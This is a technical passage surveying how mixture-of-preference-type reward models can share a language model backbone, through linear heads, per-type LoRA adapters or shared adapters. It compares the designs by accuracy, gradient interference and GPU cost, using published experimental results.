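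A frozen backbone also limits what small types gain from sharing. The heads use the same features, but each learns its weights only from its own type's data, so the majority's comparisons don't help train the minority's head. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the usual design, which they compare against, as a single trainable neuron per group on top of a frozen backbone. The weak results for small minorities in their experiments are therefore evidence against separate heads as much as against separate full models. One simple correction is to penalise the distance between $w_k$ and a common head fitted to everyone's data, instead of the size of $w_k$, so that a type with little data stays close to the average preference. Another is to build the heads from a common basis.

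### Preferences that a linear head cannot express

A head can only reweight the features $\phi$ that the backbone computes. If $\phi$ does not encode a preference linearly, no choice of $w_k$ will recover it, however much data the type has.

This can happen even when $\phi$ contains all the relevant information. Suppose a user prefers formal answers to formal prompts and casual answers to casual ones. One entry of $\phi$ records the formality of the prompt and another the formality of the answer, each as +1 or −1. When we subtract the features of the rejected answer from those of the preferred one, the prompt entry cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. The answer entry gives +2 for formal prompts and −2 for casual ones. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, the best weight on this entry is zero, and the head predicts 50% on every comparison. An extra feature recording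 whether the answer's formality matches the prompt's would let the head represent this preference, and a trained backbone could learn to compute it.

A mixture can hide features missing from a frozen backbone by fitting extra types. Suppose a user prefers formal answers to formal prompts and casual answers to casual ones. If the model assigns a type to each comparison, EM can explain this user's choices with one type for formal answers and another for casual ones, and a gate can learn to send formal prompts to the first. The predictions become good, but both types describe one person whose taste depends on the prompt. So when a gated mixture on a frozen backbone beats a single head, the gain may come from compensating for missing features rather than from modeling disagreement between people. Assigning types to annotators is safer here, because neither type would fit all of this user's choices.

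How much a frozen backbone encodes depends on its earlier training. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compared a head on frozen features with full fine-tuning, using 8,000 preference pairs. On test data similar to the training data, the frozen version scored 62.2% and full fine-tuning scored 66.1%. The frozen version did better on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from a different source, scoring 68.8% against 65.1%. Full fine-tuning on a small dataset seems to damage general features without replacing them with better ones. According to the paper, full fine-tuning can overtake the frozen version when the dataset is large enough.

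In many multi-head models, the backbone is first trained as an ordinary reward model on everyone's comparisons, then frozen while the heads are fitted. ArmoRM shows that such a backbone can retain more information than its single reward uses. It scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, although the extra rating data and the gate also contributed to the gain.

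This is especially risky for mixtures. If half of the annotators like formal answers and the other half dislike them, the best single reward ignores formality, so training doesn't push the last layer to represent it, though an earlier layer may still do so. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studied reward models for images and text and found that a linear head on an earlier layer beat one on the last layer at every model size. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) feeds five heads with features from six layers of a frozen Qwen3 model. Those heads predict qualities that most people would want, such as accuracy and clarity. The choice of layer could matter more for tastes that cancel out in the average.

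### MiCRo's heads on a frozen reward model

MiCRo, by Shen and colleagues, is the most thorough test of latent types with separate heads. It adds linear heads and a gate to a frozen backbone, the 3-billion-parameter reward model GRM-Llama3.2-3B. The gate takes the prompt as input and has one layer of 128 units. Training took up to four hours on four A6000 GPUs.

The two main datasets contain ratings of answers on several attributes. HelpSteer2 has five (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and RPR has nine, including clarity, scientific rigour, storytelling and humour. For each attribute, Shen and colleagues treated the higher-rated answer as the winner. They dropped ties, removed training pairs on which all attributes agreed, and mixed the rest without attribute labels. This left 23,500 training comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR. The hidden types are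 therefore attributes, not groups of people, and the type can differ from one comparison to the next.

The MiCRo paper compares MiCRo with three other designs on the same backbone. The single head learns one reward from all the data. The ensemble has as many heads as MiCRo, but every head trains on every comparison with equal weight, so nothing in training makes them specialise. The static mixture uses MiCRo's mixture loss but replaces the gate with constant mixture weights.

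The MiCRo paper first tested every head on every attribute and reported the best head for each. In a second stage, each model had to combine its heads without being told which was best. MiCRo's gate received a short description of what the user wanted, after training on 50 such examples per attribute, while the static mixture kept its constant weights. The average accuracies are below, with approximate figures calculated from the percentage gains the paper reports.

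| Method | RPR, best head per attribute | RPR, heads combined | HelpSteer2, best head per attribute | HelpSteer2, heads combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| Ensemble | 0.763 | – | 0.744 | – |
| Static mixture | about 0.87 | 0.784 | about 0.80 | 0.760 |
| MiCRo | 0.921 | 0.822 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

The best-head scores overstate the accuracy of the multi-head models, because they use the test data to choose the head. RPR has only 53 to 104 test pairs per attribute. If ten heads each had a true accuracy of 80% on some attribute, each score on 80 test pairs would have a standard error of 4.5 points. With independent errors, the best of the ten would score about 87% on average. Real heads make many of the same errors, so the actual bias is smaller. The single head's score has no such bias, but the scores of the ensemble and the static mixture do, so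 those two are the fairer comparison. Most of the gain over the ensemble on RPR comes from the mixture loss, and the gate adds about five points.

The individual heads are more informative than the averages. These are some of the accuracies on RPR, in per cent:

| | Clarity | Scientific rigour | Factual accuracy | Creativity | Storytelling | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 47 | 33 | 42 | 68 | 84 | 88 |
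| MiCRo head 1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 86 | 86 | 89 |
| MiCRo head 4 | 100 | 95 | 96 | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| MiCRo head 9 | 92 | 89 | 87 | 46 | 51 | 94 |

Head 1 scores the imaginative answer higher, and head 4 the precise one. Five of the other heads also tend to favour the imaginative answer, two resemble head 4, and head 9 falls in between. The ten heads therefore learned roughly two opposed preferences and a compromise, rather than nine separate attributes. Selection on the test set can't produce a contrast as large as 9% against 100%, so the contrast shows that the frozen features encode both preferences and that the mixture loss can separate them without labels. As pooling predicts, the single head favours the imaginative attributes, which have more training pairs, so it does worse than chance on rigour.

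Combining the heads is harder than finding them. MiCRo loses ten points on RPR when the gate combines them, and on creativity the gated model scores 0.63, below the single head's 0.68. Tripling the number of examples for the gate raises this only to 0.67. HyRe, an earlier method that weights heads by how well they predict a few labelled choices, does much better, reaching 0.897 on RPR with MiCRo's heads and 16 labelled test comparisons per attribute. This fits how responsibilities are calculated, since a few choices by one person can identify a type quite well. It also suggests that a mixture with annotator-level types would perform better with the same heads.

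The static mixture's results look less secure. On HelpSteer2 it scored slightly below the single head, at 0.760 against 0.763. When Shen and colleagues repeated the RPR experiment with an 8-billion-parameter backbone, it again scored below the single head, at 0.606 against 0.622, while MiCRo reached 0.844. With constant weights, the combined heads make the same prediction for every user, so they can't serve two opposed preferences any better than one reward function can. That makes the static mixture's 0.784 on RPR with the smaller backbone surprising. All nine attribute scores behind that figure are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a static mixture trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RPR. One of the two rows is probably a copying mistake, and if it is this one, the static mixture may not have beaten the single head on RPR with either backbone.

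The large gap between MiCRo and the single head on RPR also depends on the training data. The labels in RPR's own training data contradict each other so often that a single head learns a lopsided compromise, and it scored only 0.659 on RPR. A single head trained on preference-700K, a much larger collection of general preference data, scored 0.800. MiCRo trained on preference-700K scored 0.811, about one point higher.

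### When the backbone trains too

If the backbone is trainable, all K types change the same weights. This is much cheaper than it might seem. Consider one comparison with feature difference $\delta$, and write $\gamma_k$ for its responsibilities and $p_k$ for the probability that type $k$ gives to the observed choice. The derivative of the loss with respect to $\delta$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta} = -\sum_k \gamma_k (1 - p_k)\, w_k$$

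The K heads' gradients add up to a single vector before they reach the backbone, so one backward pass through it is enough for all of them. In the running example, one pass over the data under soft assignment takes about 6.7 GPU-hours, the same as for a single reward model, compared with 33 for five copies. Training also uses the same amount of memory as a single model.

The drawback is that the contributions can work against each other, which is usually called interference. With separate heads, opposed tastes mostly do not pull the backbone in opposite directions. Let $D$ be the features of a formal answer minus those of a casual one, and suppose annotator A picks the formal answer and B the casual one. With a single head $w$ and no initial preference, A's choice pushes $D$ along $w$ and B's pushes it along $-w$. The pushes cancel, and the backbone learns nothing about formality. If B instead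 has a separate head, $-w$, B's choice pushes $-D$ along $-w$, which is the same as pushing $D$ along $w$. Both choices then train the backbone to distinguish formal answers from casual ones.

In realistic cases, the heads both reward quality but differ on something else. Suppose the features are quality and formality, and the heads are (1, 0.5) for A and (1, −0.5) for B. If A and B make opposite choices, each with a starting probability of 50%, A's choice pushes $D$ by (0.5, 0.25) and B's by (−0.5, 0.25), for a total of (0, 0.5). The formality parts add, and the quality parts cancel, as they should, because a disagreement about formality is not evidence about quality.

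*GRAIN* (2026) diagnoses harmful cancellation when the total gradient is small and the cosine similarity between the groups' gradients is negative. The example shows why a multi-head model needs both conditions. The cosine between the two pushes is −0.6, but their sum is nearly as long as either one, so the backbone still learns. With identical heads, the cosine would be −1 and the sum zero. The risk is therefore greatest early in training, when the heads still resemble each other and their gradients cancel almost as they would with a single head. *GRAIN* also found that the same model on the same data can train normally or suffer chronic cancellation, depending only on its random initialisation. Fitting the heads on a frozen backbone, then unfreezing it once they differ, seems a sensible precaution, though none of these experiments tests it.

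A small type is therefore at greater risk from other types needing different features than from their having opposed tastes. Suppose only 5% of annotators care a lot about whether an answer cites its sources. Their comparisons supply about a twentieth of the weight in the shared gradient, and the other 95% don't train the backbone to represent citations. If capacity is short, the backbone represents features that the majority uses instead. The small type's rewards also drift without any new evidence about it. An update that changes an answer's features by $\Delta\phi$ changes its reward under type $k$ by $w_k \cdot \Delta\phi$, whichever annotator's comparison caused the update.

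Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, measured how the effect of mixing datasets varies with model size. They trained reward models on five preference datasets, either separately or all together. The datasets cover helpfulness, harmlessness, web answers, summaries and general chat. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

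| Backbone | Accuracy, separate models | Accuracy, one mixed model | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65.5% | 62.4% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66.1% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2 7B | 69.3% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2 13B | 71.5% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Mixing the datasets lowers accuracy by three points for the smallest model and by almost nothing for the two larger ones, as we would expect if the types compete for capacity. But these models had one head rather than five, and a large enough backbone can infer from the prompt which dataset's preferences apply, because a summary request looks different from a general question. When two people type the same prompt and want different things, the backbone can't infer from the prompt whose preferences apply, so the separate heads have to represent the difference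 in preferences.

The calibration figures could matter more for EM than the accuracies, because calibration gets worse at every size. The E-step multiplies predicted probabilities over all of an annotator's choices, so modest overconfidence in each prediction can turn into near-certainty about the wrong type.

Zeng and colleagues also note that training on a plain mixture implicitly weights each source by its share of the data, so the model drifts towards the largest source. They replace these shares with weights that minimise the length of the combined gradient, which they compute on the reward head alone to save time. At 1.4 billion parameters, this raised accuracy from 62.4% to 63.3% and brought the calibration error back to 0.036. The head-only shortcut would not carry over directly to a mixture with K heads, because each type's head gradient involves different parameters. A developer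 would have to compare gradients with respect to the features instead.

A simpler way to protect a small type is to multiply its loss by $1/\eta_k$, so that a type with a 5% share counts as much as any other. Each of its comparisons then has twenty times its normal weight, which makes the updates noisier, and training no longer maximises the mixture likelihood. For groups with known labels, *PAFO* (2026) instead trains one reward model on everybody, treats it as the majority's model, and continues fine-tuning it on each minority's data. This protects the minority's features from the majority's later updates, but the groups no longer share a backbone.

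Sharing a trainable backbone still has an advantage, because a small type's head can use what the backbone learns about good answers from the majority's comparisons. Separate heads on frozen features don't allow this transfer. Whether a small type gains or loses overall depends on how much its preferences overlap with everyone else's.

### Three heads against three copies of GPT-2

Bohne and colleagues compared heads with full copies directly, in mixture DPO. They started from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on film reviews. The model wrote completions for 25,000 prompts, and three automatic reward functions judged pairs of completions on sentiment, informativeness and grammar. One version of the mixture had three heads on one GPT-2 and the other had three complete copies. The table gives the rewards of text generated by the whole mixture on 10,000 test prompts:

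| Model | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Three heads, one GPT-2 | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Three full copies | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 |

The copies score slightly higher than the heads on sentiment and informativeness. They seem to score almost twice as high on grammar, which would be a strong argument against sharing a backbone. The heads were trained for three epochs and the copies for one, so if anything the comparison favoured the heads.

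But the grammar figure is probably wrong. An appendix to the same paper reports results for the copies again, after three epochs, with the same sentiment and informativeness scores but a grammar score of 0.232. The three copies individually score 0.232, 0.198 and 0.243 on grammar there, so a mixture of them could hardly reach 0.465, which is about twice 0.232. With the appendix figure, the heads are slightly better on grammar and slightly worse on the other two criteria. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to use full copies, at least for GPT-2 and these criteria. Neither version beats ordinary DPO on informativeness.

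The heads also may not have specialised much. Bohne and colleagues report responsibilities of 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, each averaged over the comparisons from the head's corresponding criterion. With equal mixture weights, 0.35 means that a head gave a typical choice a probability only about 8% higher than the other two heads did, such as 0.54 instead of 0.50. The head at 0.31 had less than an equal share, one third, of the responsibility for the comparisons it supposedly specialised in.

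Clear specialisation would have produced higher averages, even from single comparisons. A head that gave its own criterion's choices a probability of 0.9, while the other two gave them 0.5, would average 0.47, far above the reported values. The heads produce somewhat different text. One scores 0.720 on sentiment, compared with 0.616 and 0.632 for the others, but it is also practically tied for first on informativeness. Fixing all mixture weights at one third gave nearly the same results as learning them (0.646, 0.318 and 0.239). The heads look more like three mildly different models than three preference types.

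The second experiment used two heads and a gate, for film reviews and book reviews. Compared with ordinary DPO, a learned gate raised the sentiment reward from 0.603 to 0.639 on films and from 0.648 to 0.734 on books. But both groups wanted positive reviews, so the heads had to adapt only to different subjects, not to conflicting tastes.

A head is also larger in these experiments than in MiCRo, because in mixture DPO it has to produce a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With 4,096 features and 128,000 tokens, each type needs 524 million weights. Five types need 2.6 billion, about a third of the running example's backbone. The M-step is also no longer convex, even with a frozen backbone, because the implicit reward is not linear in the head's weights. Most of the advantages of heads therefore apply only to explicit reward models.

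At a larger scale, the nearest comparison comes from ensembles, in which several reward models learn the same preferences and the developer averages their outputs. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three heads jointly with one 7-billion-parameter Llama backbone and compared them with three separate models. The separate models did better when the ensemble picked the best of many answers generated by a language model. On MT-Bench, a test with multi-turn questions, the heads scored 4.20 and the separate models 4.16, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.14. The MT-Bench scores are hard to interpret because the paper attributes them to language models trained by reinforcement learning, but also reports that loading several separate reward models made such training impossible. Zhang and colleagues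 warn that a fully shared backbone may considerably limit how much ensemble members can differ. This limit could be a bigger problem for a mixture, because preference types need to disagree about what is good, while ensemble members only need to make different errors.

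## One shared backbone with a low-rank adapter for each type

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, gives each preference type a small correction to the shared backbone, whose own weights stay frozen. Edward Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a way to fine-tune language models with fewer trainable parameters. In a mixture reward model, it falls between separate heads and full copies. Each type can change the features its head uses, but needs well under 1% of the parameters of a full copy.

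### How an adapter changes a layer

Most of a language model's parameters are in large weight matrices. A matrix $W$ takes the vector $u$ that enters a layer and returns $Wu$. LoRA adds a second path beside it, with its own two matrices for each type $k$:

$$h = Wu + s\,B_k A_k u$$

$A_k$ is an $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix and $B_k$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix, where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of entries in $u$ and $h$. The rank $r$ is small, often 16, and the constant $s$ sets the strength of the correction. Each row of $A_k$ measures one property of the input, and the layer adds the matching column of $B_k$ to its output in proportion to that measurement. With rank 16, a type can make sixteen such additions at every matrix.

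Training starts with random numbers in $A_k$ and zeros in $B_k$, so the correction is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the backbone. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. The gradients for the two matrices are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial B_k} = s\, g\,(A_k u)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_k} = s\, B_k^\top g\, u^\top$$

The gradient with respect to $A_k$ is zero as long as $B_k$ is zero. The first step therefore changes only $B_k$, and both matrices change from the second step on. In a mixture, the zero start also gives all types the same initial features, so something else has to distinguish the types.

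### Forty-two million parameters for each type

An adapter on one matrix has $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters. If the running example's backbone has the shape of Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers, rank-16 adapters on every linear layer come to:

| Matrices in each layer | Size of each | Adapter parameters, together |
|---|---|---|
| Attention: query and output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 262,144 |
| Attention: key and value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 163,840 |
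| Feed-forward: three matrices | 14,336 × 4,096 | 884,736 |
| One layer | | 1,310,720 |
| All 32 layers | | 41.9 million |

That is about 0.5% of the backbone. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state for one type takes 0.67 GB, compared with 128 GB for a full copy. The frozen backbone needs no gradients or optimiser averages, so it takes 16 GB regardless of the number of types. Five types therefore need about 19 GB before activations, compared with 640 GB for five full copies. With adapters, an 80 GB GPU has about 60 GB left for activations.

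The saving grows with the model. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *LoRAFusion*, put the training state of Llama 3.1 70B at 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB with a rank-16 adapter. Frozen weights take up nearly all of the 142 GB, and a developer can shrink them by storing them in fewer bits. Tran and Yu (2026), in *EpiLoRA*, trained an adapter for a 27-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB GPU by keeping the backbone in an 8-bit format. At 16 bits, the weights alone would not have fitted on that GPU.

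Adapters suit mixture DPO particularly well. A separate head there needs 524 million weights, and an adapter is about a twelfth of that size. The backbone with its adapters switched off can also serve as the reference model, which avoids keeping another copy.

### Different features for each type

In the earlier example, 5% of annotators care whether an answer cites its sources. Suppose a middle layer detects citations, but the final hidden vector no longer carries that information because the backbone's earlier training did not require it there. A linear head on the final vector cannot recover the information, but an adapter can read it in the middle layer and add it in a direction that later layers preserve. Because the backbone is frozen, the majority's later updates cannot erase it either.

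Adapters can also help with the user who likes formal answers to formal prompts and casual answers to casual ones. The attention layers let the model use the prompt while it processes the answer, and the feed-forward layers combine properties non-linearly. An adapter's small changes to these layers could therefore produce a feature that represents whether the answer's formality matches the prompt's.

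The adapters increase computation. Once the first adapter has changed a hidden vector, the types' hidden vectors differ, and every later layer has to run separately for each type. Systems that serve many adapters have the same problem. Kliukovkin (2026) notes in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* that the intermediate results a model stores for a prompt under one adapter are generally invalid under another.

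Training a single adapter does take less arithmetic than training a full copy. Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are for the forward pass, two carry the gradient back through the network, and two compute the gradient of the weights. A frozen matrix doesn't need the last two. One M-step under soft assignment then costs:

| Design with five types | GPU-hours per M-step |
|---|---|
| Five full copies | 33 |
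| Five adapters on a frozen backbone | 22 |
| Five heads on a trainable backbone | 6.7 |

In practice, the advantage over full copies may be smaller than this or disappear. On a single 4,096 × 4,096 layer, Zhu and colleagues found that adding an adapter cut throughput by about 40% in the forward pass and 36% in the backward pass. The adapter adds little arithmetic, but the GPU has to move the large input and output vectors to and from memory several more times, which raised memory traffic to 2.64 times its usual level. Each operation then takes about 1.6 times as long, which cancels the one-third saving from freezing. Their kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, merges several of these steps and makes the adapted layer 1.27 times as fast on average.

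A developer could save more compute by adapting only the upper layers. If the types share the lower 24 layers and have adapters in the top 8, the lower part runs once for all five types and needs no backward pass. By the same arithmetic, an M-step then takes about 7 GPU-hours, close to the figure for shared heads. The risk, as in the citation example, is that the output of layer 24 might no longer contain the information a small type needs.

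### Training five adapters at once

The simplest way to train K adapters is to loop over the types while the backbone stays in GPU memory. For each type, the developer switches on its adapter, processes a batch weighted by that type's responsibilities, and updates the adapter. All five adapters and their optimiser averages fit in memory together, so switching between them takes almost no time.

The alternative is to mix types in one batch. The GPU multiplies all rows of the batch by $W$ in one large operation, and a grouped kernel then applies each type's $A_k$ and $B_k$ to that type's rows, handling all types in a single launch. This can reduce the GPU's idle time, which is considerable when batches are small. It doesn't reduce the arithmetic, because a comparison that trains all five types has to appear in the batch five times, once for each adapter.

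Zuo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, timed this with 32 adapters of mixed rank on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and short maths problems:

| Batch size for each adapter | One adapter after another | Mixed batch, grouped kernel | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,017 s | 395 s | 5.1× |
| 2 | 1,098 s | 296 s | 3.7× |
| 4 | 599 s | 241 s | 2.5× |

The gain halves as the batch grows from one to four, because a larger batch keeps the GPU busy by itself. In the running example, a batch of just eight comparisons has 16,000 tokens and goes through a model eight times as large, so mixing five types would probably gain much less. Zuo and colleagues also report speed-ups of up to 9.5 times on one GPU and 13.8 times on several, but those come from hyperparameter searches in which the system stops weak runs early. A mixture can't drop its weakest type in the same way, because it needs all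 of them.

Zhu and colleagues report results closer to the running example. They trained four adapters together on Llama 3.1 8B with one H100 GPU, and throughput averaged 1.26 times that of ordinary training. They attribute most of the gain to the faster kernel, which would help a single adapter just as much.

Joint training helps more when the backbone is too large for one GPU. Developers commonly use a pipeline, which puts successive groups of layers on different GPUs, and each GPU spends part of its time waiting for the others. Batches from another adapter can fill that idle time. With four pipeline stages, Zhu and colleagues measured idle time of 44% with one adapter, 15% with two and 11% with four. On Llama 3.1 70B, their whole system was 1.64 times as fast as the standard one. This works because the adapters' training jobs are independent, as they are in an M-step with fixed responsibilities.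 If the developer recomputes responsibilities at every batch, each type's next update depends on all the other types' rewards, and some of the idle time would return.

Training jobs can also run more slowly together than apart, as Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) found for some pairs in *tLoRA*. In their tests, an earlier system, *mLoRA* (2023), often did worse than training every adapter separately. The complete *tLoRA* system, which combines a faster kernel with a scheduler that chooses which jobs to run together, raised throughput by 1.2 to 1.8 times, though some of these results came from simulation. The difficulty comes from combining jobs that differ in rank, batch size and number of GPUs. The adapters of one mixture can have the same rank and be trained on the same comparisons, so they should be about the easiest case for joint training.

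Software for training several adapters on one backbone is still changing quickly. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for training language models by reinforcement learning, has an experimental mode in which several adapters share one backbone while generating answers and training on them. After fitting the mixture, a developer would want this mode to train a separate policy for each type without storing K language models.

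### Using the adapters after training

Once training ends, the developer can add $sB_kA_k$ to $W$ permanently. The merged model runs at the speed of the original backbone, but each type then needs its own 16 GB copy. A separate adapter takes 84 MB, so the backbone and five adapters fit in 16.4 GB, compared with 80 GB for five merged models. Tran and Yu point out that merging also works badly with low-precision weights, because rounding to the coarser format can erase a small correction.

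Five adapters are few by the standards of current serving systems. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 of them and found that the typical main experiment used 20 adapters. S-LoRA went up to 2,000. The speeds of these systems are much harder to compare. Reported gains over vLLM, a widely used serving engine, range from a few per cent to 57.9 times, but Kliukovkin found that papers used the name "vLLM" for at least five different baselines. Some used the engine's own support for multiple adapters, and others ran a separate merged model for each adapter. S-LoRA and Punica defined the problem in late 2023, but the code of both is now archived.

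Recent throughput gains over a well-tuned baseline are modest. With 32 adapters in use at once, Tran and Yu's system delivered 1.05 to 1.09 times the throughput of vLLM on seven of nine combinations of GPU and model. They also found that, when a model generates text for a single user, one rank-64 adapter adds 16% to the latency with a 16-bit backbone and 43% with a 4-bit one, because the lower precision speeds up only the backbone.

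These latency figures matter for K policies that generate answers one token at a time. A reward model processes the many tokens of a finished answer together in a single pass, so its adapter overhead should be closer to the training overhead.

### Adapters in reward-model ensembles

The direct comparison of heads, adapters and full copies comes from work on ensembles. Zhang and colleagues compared three heads, three adapters and three separate models. The adapters did poorly at first because the backbone had never learned to predict rewards. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the whole backbone with three heads on one preference dataset, then trained an adapter and a head for each ensemble member on a second, human-labeled dataset.

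| Ensemble of three | MT-Bench score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 4.16 | 0.14 |
| Heads on one backbone | 4.20 | 0.10 |
| Adapters on one backbone | 4.35 | 0.12 |

The adapters' lead over the heads is 0.15, about one standard error of the difference. When the ensembles picked the best of many generated answers, the adapters matched the separate models, which had beaten the heads. But only the adapter version finished its training on human labels alone, and this difference in data order may account for part of the gain. The failure of the first attempt is more useful for a mixture, because it suggests starting type-specific adapters from a backbone that is already a decent reward model.

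Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five adapters for Llama 2 7B on human judgements of helpfulness. The ensemble predicted 71.0% of test choices correctly, compared with 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. On a much smaller backbone, the difference was 0.3 points. Zhai and colleagues did not test a single adapter or an ensemble of full models, so the gain could come from averaging five predictions as easily as from anything specific to adapters.

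They also found that the five members were too similar for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty. To fix this, they stacked the five $A$ matrices and added a term that rewards a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. The stack would have rank $r$ if all five matrices were identical and rank $5r$ if all their rows were independent. The nuclear norm is a smooth substitute for this rank. With the added term, accuracy rose to 72.0%.

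The types in a mixture have to rank answers differently, and the nuclear norm would help with that only indirectly at best. Two adapters can have completely independent $A$ matrices and still rank every pair of answers the same way.

### One adapter for each labelled capability

Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, came closer to a mixture, with adapters that learn different criteria. The system first sorts prompts into five kinds of task, such as roleplay and text creation, and has a separate reward model for each. Within a task, training has three phases:

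1. Fine-tune the whole backbone, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, on 60% of the task's human comparisons.
2. Freeze it and train one rank-32 adapter for each capability that matters in the task. Roleplay has six, including empathy and conversational sense.
3. Freeze the adapters too, and train a small network on the remaining 40% of the comparisons to combine their outputs into one reward.

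The labels for the second phase came from a commercial language model, which judged every pair of answers on one capability at a time. Quan had it judge each pair twice, once in each order, and kept only the pairs where the two verdicts agreed.

On roleplay, the fully fine-tuned backbone predicted 56% of the human test choices. The adapters reached 80% to 86% on their own capabilities, and the combined model reached 68% on the human choices. Adapters on only the query and value matrices were therefore enough to learn quite distinct criteria. The adapters' scores are also high partly because their labels came from one language model, which is more consistent than a group of people, and the filter removed its doubtful cases.

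The rise from 56% to 68% is harder to attribute to the adapters, because the combined model also had the extra capability labels and the other 40% of the human data. Quan reports an advantage of 6 to 8 points over ensembles trained on the same human comparisons, but those ensembles had no capability labels either. Training one task's model took about 80 hours on A100 GPUs, roughly eight times as long as training an ordinary reward model of the same size.

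None of these studies used EM to fit adapters to hidden types. In the ensembles of Zhang and colleagues and of Zhai and colleagues, every member learns the same preferences, and Quan's adapters learn criteria with known labels. The experiments make it plausible that one backbone can support several distinct reward functions, but they don't test whether adapters make hidden types easier or harder to find. A flexible adapter could make them easier to find by representing a real type more accurately, or harder by fitting an accidental group of annotators well enough for the next E-step to keep them together.

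### Rank and training length for a small type

In the running example, a type with a 5% share has about 5,000 comparisons to train an adapter with 42 million parameters. Even at rank 1, the adapter has 2.6 million parameters, and limiting it to the query and value matrices still leaves 426,000, or 85 per comparison. A small type can therefore overfit at any rank, so the developer has to rely mainly on stopping early or penalising large corrections. Stopping early helps because the adapter's correction starts at zero, so brief training keeps it close to the backbone.

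Training length needs care with Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Under soft assignment, a type with a 5% share has much smaller gradients than a majority type, but Adam scales them up. The small type's adapter therefore gets about as many updates as the other adapters, and of about the same size, but based on much less evidence. A lower learning rate or fewer steps for small types would compensate.

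Adapter training is sensitive to such settings anyway. Zuo and colleagues ran DPO on a 32-billion-parameter model with 60 combinations of learning rate, batch size and rank, and accuracy ranged from nearly 80% down to about 53%. Batches of up to 16 worked best, and results got worse above 32. If five types share one configuration, it may work well for the large types but train a small type's adapter badly, and the next E-step would then reassign that type's annotators to the others.

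Speed is hardly a reason to choose a low rank, since Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference in throughput between ranks 16 and 32. The median rank of the 7,051 public adapters Kliukovkin counted is 16, but most of those adapters have nothing to do with preferences. The sensible test is accuracy on held-out comparisons, measured separately for each type.

Grouped kernels can handle adapters of different ranks, but giving large types a higher rank than small ones would tend to move borderline annotators towards the large types. This is because the E-step usually compares types on the same comparisons that trained them, where a more flexible adapter has an advantage whether or not it describes the annotator better. One possible correction is to train on forty of each annotator's fifty comparisons and compute the responsibilities from the other ten, although this leaves less evidence about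 the annotator's type.

### A common adapter for general quality

Like a separate head on a frozen backbone, a small type's adapter learns nothing from the majority's comparisons during the M-step. A common adapter makes that transfer possible:

$$h = Wu + s\,B_0A_0u + s\,B_kA_ku$$

All 100,000 comparisons train $A_0$ and $B_0$, and only type $k$'s share of them trains $A_k$ and $B_k$. The extra adapter takes 0.67 GB.

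A penalty on the size of every correction makes the common adapter learn what the types have in common. Without it, the equation gives the same rewards whether the common adapter learns a correction for factual accuracy or all five type-specific adapters learn it and the common one stays at zero. The penalty favours the common adapter because storing the same correction five times incurs five times the penalty of storing it once. It also keeps a type with little data close to the common reward function, much as a penalty towards a common head does.

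Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, use a similar structure for a similar reason. Each layer of their reward model has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Because preference datasets are small, each expert is trained on too few examples, so they add one expert that is always active and learns what holds across all prompts. Their work supports a common adapter by analogy but does not test one, because the experts are complete feed-forward blocks, in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and are averaged into a single reward model at the end.

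The other route is to train in stages, as Zhang and colleagues and Quan both did. The developer first trains an ordinary reward model on everybody's data, freezes it, and then fits the type-specific adapters. This is simpler, and every type starts from a reasonable estimate of quality. Pooled training may drop contested features from the last layer, but an adapter can still recover them from earlier layers.

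Pooling everyone's data does not always improve accuracy. When Quan trained one small model on roleplay, chitchat and text creation together, its accuracy on roleplay was 52.0%, compared with 56.7% for a model trained on roleplay alone, and accuracy on the other two tasks fell by about three points each. Those were different tasks, though, and people who judge the same answers probably have more in common. Instead of adding a complete common adapter, the model can also share one of the two factors, $A$ or $B$, across types.

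## Sharing reward bases and adapter factors between types

A preference type's head or adapter can be a combination of parts shared by all types. Everyone's comparisons then train the shared parts, and the type's own comparisons only have to determine how to combine them. Heads benefit much more from this sharing than adapters do.

### Heads as weighted sums of basis rewards

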